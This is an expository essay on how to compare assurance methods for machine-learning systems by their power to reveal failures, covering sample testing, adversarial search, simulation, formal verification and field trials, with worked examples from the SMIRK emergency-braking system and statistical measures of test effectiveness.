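# Comparing Assurance Methods for Machine-Learning Systems by Their Power to Reveal Failures

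## Learned systems, failures and the methods used to check them

In engineering, assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data. Engineers can test such a system on samples, search for inputs that make it fail, run it in a simulator, prove mathematical statements about it, or observe it in the field. These methods differ in the resources they require and the failures they can find. A method's detection power is the chance that it reveals a failure that is present, using a stated amount of resources. If a method has low detection power, a clean result is weak evidence that the system is free of failures, however much work went into the test.

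### From requirements to data

A camera-based object detector, for example, takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. To build it, people collected images, drew the correct boxes on them, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the weights of a neural network, often many millions of numbers, until the network's boxes were close to the hand-drawn ones. No programmer specified what a pedestrian looks like. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) follows this process from the start, where it still resembles ordinary engineering. In its example, the requirements for a classifier of British road signs derive from those for the self-driving car that will use it. The engineer then turns the requirements into a data set and a loss function (a measure of training error), and the training procedure uses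 only these. In *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance for autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it learns.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tried to write down the full requirement for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. When radar picks up an object ahead, an older detector, YOLOv5, decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes. One written requirement is that the detector shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios where the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision. It leaves "pedestrian" undefined, but twenty further requirements on the data show what the team meant. They call for upright people from every angle, at distances of 10 to 100 metres, inside labelled boxes at most 10% larger than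 the smallest box that would hold the whole person. Eight figures from the simulator's catalogue represented all pedestrians. The only child was a boy, and the only road worker was a man. The written requirements do not settle whether someone on crutches is a pedestrian. The data include no such people, which in practice excludes them from the definition.

### Failures, faults and oracles

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to check. A failure is behaviour in a given situation that violates what people require of the system, and a fault is a defect in the model, data, code or design that causes one or more failures. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* links faults to failures in a chain, building on the standard taxonomy in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. When activated,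 a fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and the failure of one part may be a fault in the larger system.

*Mutation Testing framework for Machine Learning* (2021) quotes the 1990 IEEE glossary, which defines a "data sensitive fault" as one that causes a failure only in response to some particular pattern of data. Most faults in a trained model are of this sort, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. SMIRK had such a fault because its training images showed few objects at close range. The component that screens out unfamiliar objects could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person when either stood near the car. Even a thousand test images taken at 50 metres would not have revealed the problem. The team restricted the screening to objects at least 10 metres away.

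Whether a fault matters depends on the operating conditions, meaning the situations the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. SMIRK's designers kept the situations simple (a single-lane country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian). They had more to decide about the frequencies. Adult men are 39% of Sweden's population, 31% of the pedestrians in accidents with vehicles and 57% of those who die in them. The team gave men 50% of the data, close to their share of the deaths, after adding women for fairness. One could argue for any of these figures, and each would produce a different overall failure rate for a detector that does worse on some groups than on others.

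A test also needs an oracle, the software engineer's term for whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is a failure. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) lists the usual candidates: a specification in checkable form, another program, a past version of the same system, or a human inspector. Learned systems seem to lack oracles mainly because the correct output for a new input is not known in advance, though *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the shortage to the systems' randomness and to their changing as they learn. A detector with fixed weights normally gives the same boxes for the same image every time, but nobody has the right boxes for a new street photograph until a person has drawn them.

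The substitutes for hand-drawn labels can all miss failures. A tester can run several detectors on the same images and treat disagreement as a sign of failure, but detectors that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. Simple rules catch some errors; *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes one that raises a flag when the box around a car contains other boxes. Comparing outputs with recorded past behaviour also takes little effort, but it cannot reveal a fault that was already there when the recording began, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out for conventional software. Waiting for the program to crash doesn't help much either, since a detector can overlook a pedestrian while its software runs normally.

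### Wrong outputs and failures of the whole system

Many wrong outputs do no harm. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the labelled box shared at least half of the area they covered together. A child almost 80 metres away occupies only a few pixels, so a slightly misplaced box around the child counts as a false positive, even though the car should still brake. Borg and colleagues therefore used "false positive" for the model and "ghost braking" for a car that brakes without cause.

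Other components can also catch a model's errors, but they can introduce new ones. On the final test images within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector alone produced 0.21 false positives per hundred images, about twice the permitted 0.1. Adding the screening component reduced this to 0.015. But the component also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the share missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the limit of 7%.

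Harm can also come from outputs that are individually acceptable. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested networks that steer a car from camera images. In offline tests, they gave the network a fixed sequence of images and averaged the absolute error in its steering angles. In online tests, the network steered a simulated car in a closed loop, so each command changed the car's direction and therefore the next image. They measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and counted 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation.

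Offline and closed-loop tests can disagree because small steering errors can accumulate on the road. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing half a degree away from the lane's direction drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second, and reaches 1.5 metres in under nine seconds. Errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel, while errors of the same size in one direction add up, but the offline average is the same for both. Ul Haq and colleagues found many closed-loop violations where there had been no large prediction error offline, whereas every large offline error led to a severe violation. Their results come from one kind of steering network, but errors can accumulate in the same way in any system whose outputs change its later inputs.

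### The methods

There is no agreed list of assurance methods. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the computational ones, including searching for failures, estimating their probability, formal analysis and monitoring. Field trials and reading documents should be considered alongside these.

Sample testing is the simplest method. The tester draws inputs from the operating conditions, or from a data set that resembles them, keeps them out of training, and compares the model's outputs with the labels. This gives an estimated failure rate and a list of the inputs on which the model failed. SMIRK's final sample test used 208,884 images of human figures and objects that did not appear in the training data.

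Deliberate search looks for inputs that cause failures instead of testing typical ones. A search program may follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most, or it may create new traffic scenarios by altering or combining those that came closest to a collision. It works on a model or a simulated system and returns counterexamples, specific inputs or sequences of events that violate the specification. Engineers call this search falsification when it does not try to prove that no counterexample exists.

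Simulation runs a software copy of the system and its surroundings, often with the real control code inside. It records each run and any violation in it. Its typical use in safety work is to find failures caused by disturbances in the environment (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Sample tests and searches can both run in a simulator.

Formal verification checks whether a property holds for a mathematical description, either of the network itself or of a simplified system and its environment. A verification program covers every case that the description allows and returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer. If the verifier is sound, any property it proves holds for the description, but whether that property also holds for the real system depends on how well the description fits it.

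A field trial tests the real system in real surroundings, usually with real people. It produces measurements and observed failures from a small number of runs, and some of these failures may be ones nobody thought to include in a model.

Reviewers of data and design examine documents, data sets and code without running the system, and report suspected faults. During SMIRK's formal inspections, reviewers noticed that the specification lacked requirements for the detector to cope with pedestrians of all sizes and all appearances. No test against that specification could have exposed the gap. Programs can do part of the review. Khlaaf and Ryan used an industrial code analyser on the source code of a YOLO detector and found unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network.

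Monitoring in use checks the real system on the inputs it receives in operation and raises alarms. SMIRK's screening component is one such monitor. It uses a second network, trained to reproduce images of pedestrians, which reproduces unfamiliar objects badly. When the reproduction error is large, the system rejects the detection. Monitoring gives late warning, because the system is already in the situation when the alarm is raised.

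### Realism against coverage

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied three of these methods to one task, in which a robot hands an object to a person, and arranged them by how they trade coverage against realism. Formal verification covers every possible execution of its model, but the model leaves out most of the physics. A simulator includes the movement of arms and objects but can only sample the possible runs. The laboratory experiment is the most realistic but has the least coverage, because the need for volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment limits the number of runs. A team can shift this balance by spending more, for example on a more detailed simulator, but extra detail makes each run slower and a formal model much harder to check exhaustively.

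Faster computers will not remove the trade-off. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, estimate that trying every input to a program that adds two 32-bit integers would take about 30,000 years at a billion tests per second. They overstate the number of inputs, which is actually 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all would take about 585 years, which is still impractical. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels. Even with only 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible images has about 870,000 digits.

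Any practical method therefore makes mistakes, and Pezzè and Young classify methods by the kind of mistake they make. Testing is optimistic because it may accept a system that has a failure, which is false assurance. A conservative analysis is pessimistic because it may reject a sound system, which is a false alarm. People cope badly with a long list of supposed faults when most are spurious, so a pessimistic method is less safe in practice than it looks.

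They also describe a third option, which is to check an easier property in place of the one that matters. Much formal work on neural networks does this. Nobody can state mathematically what "detects pedestrians" means for an array of pixels, so researchers instead prove that small changes to a given image leave the answer unchanged. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that this supports any claim worth making about safety, since nobody can list in advance the images around which the property ought to hold. Their doubt is fair for a whole perception system. It is weaker where engineers can state the required behaviour exactly, and they themselves call formal verification promising for such cases.

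### Verification and validation

A system may pass every check and still be the wrong system. Verification compares it with its specification; validation compares it with what people actually need. In the vocabulary of Pezzè and Young, a system that matches its specification is dependable and one that meets its real goals is useful, and since people write specifications, and make mistakes in them, a system can easily be the first without being the second. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else. As Ashmore and colleagues explain, they mean the repeated evaluation of a model during training, which helps them to adjust the training algorithm. A good score on a "validation set" is no evidence about users' needs.)

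SMIRK illustrates the difference. In 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian on a collision course, the detector identified the pedestrian at the first possible frame every time and the car braked, but two runs still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before it hit. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car that was doing 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed before it hit. Both runs satisfied the system requirement, which was to begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements also restrict the detector to people in an upright pose, so a person who has fallen in the road is outside the specification, and verification would not count missing that person as a failure.

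A system can also be right to break a rule. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that briefly takes the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A checker that tests only for compliance with the traffic rules would report a failure. Validation therefore depends on human judgement, and people may disagree about whether to write such an exception into the specification. Lawmakers do not all accept these exceptions. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, forbade speeding even in life-threatening situations.

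### Why defence is a hard setting

SMIRK operates on a country road where nobody wants its detector to fail. Borg and colleagues left security aside because they followed ISO 21448, a car-safety standard that covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attack. A military system has an opponent who wants it to fail and will change his behaviour once he learns what it misses. Suppose a detector misses one vehicle in a thousand under test, and that vehicle was covered by a tarpaulin. If the opponent notices, most of his vehicles may have tarpaulins within a month. He then partly determines the operating conditions, so a failure rate measured at the old frequency of tarpaulins no longer applies.

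Data from real use are also scarce. In peacetime there are few images of an opponent's equipment as it would look in combat. Ashmore and colleagues observe that in any field some data are too costly, too slow or too dangerous to collect, and that engineers fill the gap with artificial samples. These samples reflect the developers' assumptions about what the system will encounter, and a test should also check those assumptions.

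Finally, trials are expensive. Webster and colleagues could carry out only a few runs, even with a single robot in a laboratory. A military trial may need a range, crews, vehicles or aircraft, and people to play the enemy, in addition to meeting any defence rules on testing. If the budget allows twenty independent runs, a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once.

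## How the power to reveal failures is defined and measured

One measure of detection power is the chance that a given number of runs will expose a failure. For example, twenty runs have a 2% chance of exposing a one-in-a-thousand failure. Researchers also use several other measures, and the choice of measure can change which method looks best on the same test results.

### The measures

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a set, and the system fails on a fraction θ of that set. The probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, and the expected number of failures is nθ. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, call these the P-measure and the E-measure. With θ = 0.01 and n = 100, the P-measure is 63% and the E-measure is 1. When nθ is far below 1, the two are almost equal.

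The average number of failures found per run and the probability of finding at least one can rank methods differently when failures are clustered. For example, a search program that returns a hundred near-identical failures in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, averages ten failures per run but has a 10% chance of finding any in a given run. A program that returns exactly one failure every run averages only one, but its chance of finding a failure is 100%.

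Another measure is the time or money spent to reach the first failure. If each independent test has probability θ of revealing a failure, the first failure takes 1/θ tests on average, or about a thousand tests at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The time or money each test takes matters as much as the number of tests. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* points out that more thorough analysis can make a testing technique more effective but less efficient, because the analysis takes time. Suppose a random test takes 6 minutes, so a thousand tests take 100 hours. A search program that needs 40 hours of preparation and 12 minutes per test, but reveals a failure once in a hundred tests, takes 60 hours on average to find one. If the system instead fails on 1 random input in 200, random testing takes only 20 hours, which is less than the search program's preparation time.

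Measuring the share of known faults found requires a list of the faults. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary system, so researchers often plant the faults themselves, as *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) did with eight faults created by biased training. Measuring the reduction in failure rate after repair requires knowing how often each failure would occur in use and whether the repair removed it.

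### False alarms and false assurance

Testers can also measure how often a method makes each of these two mistakes. The false-alarm rate is the share of reported failures that are spurious. If a search in a simulator reports fifty collisions and only ten could happen to the real car, the rate is 80%. A P-measure means little without this rate, because a method that flags every input never misses a failure.

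The false-assurance rate is the probability of a clean result when a failure is present. It equals one minus the P-measure, or 37% for a hundred tests at θ = 0.01. The probability that a system with a clean result has the failure is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common the failure was among candidate systems before testing. If half of all candidate systems fail once in a hundred uses and the other half never fail, about 27% of those that pass a hundred tests have the failure.

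These figures assume a perfect oracle. If the oracle recognises only half of all failures, the chance that a hundred tests reveal at least one drops from 63% to 39%.

### A method that finds more and achieves less

Consider a system with one fault that causes failure in 1 in 100 uses, and a hundred faults that each cause failure in 1 in a million uses. No two faults affect the same use, so the system fails in 1.01% of uses. Method A finds sixty of the small faults, method B finds only the large one, and engineers repair the faults each method finds.

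| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 60 | 1 |
| Share of the 101 faults | 59% | 1% |
| Failure rate after repair | 0.01004 | 0.0001 |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 10,040 | 100 |

Method A finds sixty times as many faults as the other method, yet it leaves a system that fails a hundred times as often. This is possible because the count gives every fault the same weight, while the failure rate weights each fault by how often it causes a failure.

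### Partition testing against random testing

Most of the theory of detection power comes from a long debate about testing ordinary software. Testers usually use partition testing, in which they divide the possible inputs into classes, such as day and night images, and test some from each. Random testing draws the same total number of inputs from the whole range, ignoring the classes. If every class were homogeneous, meaning that its inputs either all fail or all pass, one test per class would reveal every failing class. Real classes are mixed, so it is not obvious that dividing the inputs helps.

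Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, began with a simple case that favours partition testing. A random input is equally likely to fall in each of K classes, the tester takes one input per class, and all the failures lie in a single class. If the overall failure rate is θ, that class has a failure rate of Kθ, which is also the chance that partition testing finds a failure. With 50 classes and θ = 0.01, the chance is 50%, against 39% for 50 random tests. In this model, random testing is always at least 63% as effective as partition testing. At the low failure rates expected of released software, the difference disappears unless there are very many classes.

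They then varied a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos in which classes differ in size and most have low failure rates. In one version with 25 classes, each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs. Partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. By Duran and Ntafos's reckoning, 32 random tests would be as likely to find a failure as 25 partition tests, so random testing is the better choice if designing the classes takes more effort than running seven extra tests.

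Making the classes more homogeneous hardly changed these results. Partition testing gained more when Hamlet and Taylor assigned the high failure rates to classes that random inputs seldom reach. Random testing was then only 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that dividing the inputs is worthwhile when the tester already suspects where the failures are. Their suggestions for ordinary software include extra tests for code written by the least experienced programmer and code changed late in the project. For a learned system, a tester would naturally suspect situations with few training examples, such as the objects at close range that SMIRK's screening component could not distinguish from people.

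*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compares partition testing with random testing mathematically. As Chen and colleagues restate one of its results, if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing has at least as high a P-measure as random testing, wherever the failures lie. If the failures are also spread equally over the classes, the two methods have the same P-measure.

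Classes are rarely the same size. Chen and colleagues describe a more general rule, proportional sampling, which gives each class a share of the tests equal to its share of the inputs. They report a proof that this is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, whatever the program. The proof assumes that classes do not overlap, that the tester draws inputs independently and with equal probability within each class, and that both methods use the same number of tests.

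This example shows how much the guarantee helps. A detector has 10,000 possible input images, 9,000 taken by day and 1,000 at night, and fails on 100 of them. The table gives the chance that 20 tests find at least one failure.

| Allocation of the 20 tests | All failures by day | All failures at night |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 10 day, 10 night | 10.6% | 65.1% |
| 18 day, 2 night (proportional) | 18.2% | 19.0% |

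Proportional sampling is safe but gains almost nothing. A tester who splits the tests equally is betting that the failures are at night, and should have a reason to expect them there. Chen and colleagues report that a refined form of proportional sampling improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average in experiments on published programs with planted errors. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing more firmly, rejecting some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency. The example is consistent with both views, since the equal split is either the best or the worst of the three allocations depending on where the failures are, which the tester does not know.

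Researchers also disagree about what "random" means. Hamlet and Taylor mean inputs drawn with the frequencies of actual use. Chen and colleagues give every possible input the same chance, partly because the frequencies of use are often unknown, change over time and differ between users. Their θ is therefore the proportion of possible inputs that cause failures, which may be far from the failure rate that users experience.

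### Judging a method by the reliability it delivers

The P-measure counts a test campaign as a success if it finds any failure, however rare that failure would be in use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead compares methods by the failure rate that remains after engineers have fixed the problems that testing revealed. It compares operational testing, which draws inputs with the frequencies of actual use, with debug testing, which aims to find failures.

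The number of faults in a program depends on who repairs it, because two teams that debug the same program may change different lines and both cure the failure. Frankl and colleagues therefore use failure regions instead of faults. A failure region is the set of failing inputs that a particular change removes. Each region has a failure rate q, the chance that one use of the system falls in it, and a detection rate d, the chance that one test does. A region remains after T tests with probability (1 − d)^T, so the expected remaining failure rate is the sum of q(1 − d)^T over all regions. For operational testing, d equals q.

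With a single region, debug testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. If the same budget buys different numbers of tests, one multiplies each rate by its number of tests and compares the products. This approximation holds when the rates are small. For debug testing to be better when a debug test costs five times as much, the test must be more than five times as likely to hit the region.

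With several regions, the measures can disagree. Frankl and colleagues analyze a program with one large region that has a failure rate of 0.01 and five small ones with 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The target is a failure rate of 0.01 or less, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. Debug testing runs one test in each of six input classes, each containing one region. Its chance of hitting the large region is 1%, and its chance of hitting the small ones varies between cases.

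| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Expected failure rate after repair | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Debug, small regions 100% each | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Debug, small regions 70% each | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Debug, small regions 50% each | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Debug, four small regions 100%, one 1% | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

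Frankl and colleagues print 0.0010 where this table has 0.0099, but their assumptions give 0.0099. A debug tester who hits each small region half the time is eleven times as likely as an operational tester to find a failure, but is less likely to reach the target, because the operational tester gets six tries at the large region and the debug tester gets one.

Which method does better can also depend on the number of tests. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, debug testing is likely to hit one large failure region but very unlikely to hit nineteen small ones. After 400 tests, it leaves a lower expected failure rate than operational testing, 0.00226 against 0.00250. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the expected rate is down to 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the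 numbers carefully to get this result. They found it much easier to construct cases in which debug testing finds more failures but leaves the software less reliable than operational testing does.

When the remaining failures are extremely rare in use, operational testing has almost no chance of finding them, and only debug testing might bring further improvement. But debug testing cannot then show that the improvement has happened.

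The model assumes that regions do not overlap, the specification stays fixed, and testers notice every failure. It also assumes that all testers respond to a given failure with the same change, and that this change introduces no new failures. The assumption of no new failures is doubtful for a neural network, because engineers often repair one by adding data and retraining, which can alter its output on any input. Measuring the failure rate again on fresh data is therefore safer than subtracting the repaired failures from the old rate.

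The model also weights failures only by frequency. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying it separately to failures of different severity, so that common harmless failures don't outweigh a rare fatal one. If a military opponent can cause a one-in-a-million condition at will, the sixty small repairs of method A may be worth more than their calculated value.

### Thousands of failing images, one cause

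A count of failures can mislead, even setting aside how often they occur in use, because many failures can reveal the same problem. If a detector misses people in dark coats, a test set with a thousand such images yields a thousand failures but reveals only one problem. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore group failing images by similarity and count the groups. They say that "fault" is an elusive notion in neural networks but a fairly straightforward one in regular software, though Frankl and colleagues would dispute that it is straightforward in regular software.

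A program passes each failing image through VGG-16, a network already trained to classify photographs, and records the activity of one of its later layers as a list of features. It then compresses these lists to fewer dimensions, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups images whose features lie densely together. Each group counts as one fault, and a test set detects the fault if the set contains at least one image from the group.

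Later papers from overlapping teams score methods with the same procedure, including *DeepGD* (2023), on selecting test images, and *TEASMA* (2023), on judging whether a test set is adequate. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) call it highly misleading to compare methods by raw failure rates. They compared their own selection method with five others for cases where testers can label only a small part of the images. At labelling budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, it improved the fault detection rate by 10% to 19% on average over the runner-up, which varied with the data set and the budget.

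Grouping is better than counting every image, but the groups are not strictly faults. They are based on features from VGG-16, which is not the network under test. Two images with similar features may fail for unrelated reasons, and one defect may cause failures in images with very different features. The number of groups also depends on the algorithm's settings. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain that the original team chose these using two numerical scores and by inspecting heatmaps of the features in each group. HDBSCAN normally leaves isolated points outside every group, so a method gets no credit for revealing an unusual failure that occurs only once in the data.

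A score can also favor a selection method that uses the same features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measure the diversity of a test set with VGG-16 features and estimate its faults by clustering VGG-16 features. A test set spread widely over that feature space will tend to cover more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to real causes. This bias may not explain their whole result, but a comparison would be more convincing if the methods ranked in the same order when the score used a different network.

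Engineers could apply the definition of a failure region more directly by retraining the network on some images from one group and checking whether the rest of that group now passes while the other groups still fail. Even a perfect count of causes would not solve the problem of methods A and B, because it would give a cause that produces failures daily the same weight as one that produces a failure once in a decade.

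### The conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison should apply each method to the same version of the same system. If one team tests and repairs a network before a second team tests it, the failures that are easy to find will be gone, and the second team's method will look weak. Frankl and colleagues note that repairs can also change which method is better, because they change which failures remain.

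The methods must also be compared using the same specification and the same oracle. In the experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues, an offline test checked for large steering errors and a closed-loop test checked for departures from the lane. Their failure counts cannot be compared until both tests use the same requirement. Even then, a difference between oracles can distort the result. If one team counts every slightly misplaced box as a failure and another counts only missed pedestrians, the stricter team will report more failures with any method.

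Theoretical studies usually compare methods using equal numbers of tests, but this gives the methods equal budgets only if the tests require the same resources. A fair budget includes preparation, computing, labelling and the time people spend dismissing false alarms. Results at several budgets are more useful than results at one, because the method that reveals more failures early in testing can reveal fewer by the end.

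Equal analyst skill is the hardest condition to meet. In the six-region example, with the same method and budget, reducing the tester's chance of hitting each small region from 100% to 50% reduces the chance of reaching the target from 100% to 4%. Comparing an expert using one method with a novice using another may therefore measure their skill rather than the methods. Using the same analyst for both doesn't solve this, because he will remember in the second trial what he found in the first. It would be better to assign several analysts of similar experience to the methods at random. Frankl and colleagues judged such parallel campaigns on real software prohibitively expensive, which is one reason they turned to mathematics.

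## Testing on a representative sample

If a tester draws trials from the operating conditions and sees no failures, she can calculate which failure rates to rule out from the number of trials.

### What a run of clean trials shows

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the false-assurance rate, or the chance that n trials are all clean, is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995 this is just under 5%, and for any larger p it is smaller. A tester who sees 2,995 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence. In general, ruling out a failure rate of p or more at this confidence takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean trials, which is close to 3/p when p is small. If the test produces one failure, supporting the same claim takes about 60% more trials.

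| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a system that passed is good. The military trial in the earlier example allowed 20 runs, and 20 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates of about 14% or more.

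### What sampling offers that other methods lack

Only testing on a representative sample directly estimates the failure rate in use, because the sample already reflects how often each operating condition occurs. A search program may find a hundred counterexamples, and a verifier may prove a property of a network, but an operator would have to combine either result with those frequencies to estimate how often the system will fail next month.

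The required number of trials also does not depend on how complicated the system is. A thermostat and a neural network with more possible input images than anyone could list both require 2,995 trials. The tester needs no theory of why the network fails and can catch failures that nobody imagined, as long as they are common enough to appear in the sample and the oracle recognises them.

Testing on a representative sample is practical for moderate requirements, and many defence requirements may be moderate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, but simple designs help protect against the system's own faults, so designers trade one against the other. Showing that a system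 meets a target of 1 failure in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, which is easy with recorded images and hard with live aircraft.

### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation requires reliability too high to demonstrate by testing in any practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Such strict requirements are reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in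 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Repairing the system as it fails does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less.

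Engineers have also hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, but different teams' versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If three versions each failed independently once in a million executions, two would fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, testers still have to run billions of hours of trials.

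Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the same requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. A camera-based detector takes many inputs a second, so this doesn't shorten its testing. Simulation can sometimes estimate rare failures with fewer runs, but the estimate can be no more accurate than the simulator.

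Road vehicles lie between these extremes. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/p rule a driverless car would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is 5% better would take over 100 billion miles, because an improvement that small can be distinguished from chance only after more than a thousand deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that the testing would require hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

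One response is to count something more frequent. In a mailing-list exchange about these figures, Peter Bishop pointed out that about a million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. However, a car with few minor crashes could still have an unusual share of fatal ones.

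### Adding evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues replied to it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by a researcher who took part in such a reply, explains that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, and that these justify some confidence in it before it is first driven on the road.

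Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with her earlier confidence in the system. She starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. A prior that carries little information adds little to the test evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts in complete ignorance and sees 1,000 hours without failure can give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, she must either observe a billion failure-free hours or start with a very strong belief that the system is reliable.

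Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of one, for example that she is 90% sure the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The calculation then uses whichever complete prior fits her statement and leaves her with the least confidence after the test. Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, ε the stricter engineering goal, and θ her confidence that the system meets the goal. With no failures in n trials, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Her confidence that the system is acceptable is then

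θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table applies this to p = 1 in 1,000 and ε = 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean trials for 95% confidence in the requirement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure that the system meets the requirement needs more trials than the 2,995 in the classical calculation, because 95% is now the probability that the system meets it. People usually want this claim, and it is harder to establish than the classical one.

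The 2020 paper also warns that naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimism. Suppose an assessor, trying to be pessimistic, gives even odds that the system meets the goal or fails in one use out of ten. Under the same formula, 28 trials without a failure nearly rule out the worse system and make her 95% confident that the goal is met. She has ignored the more troublesome possibility that the system is slightly worse than required, in which case it would probably pass hundreds of trials.

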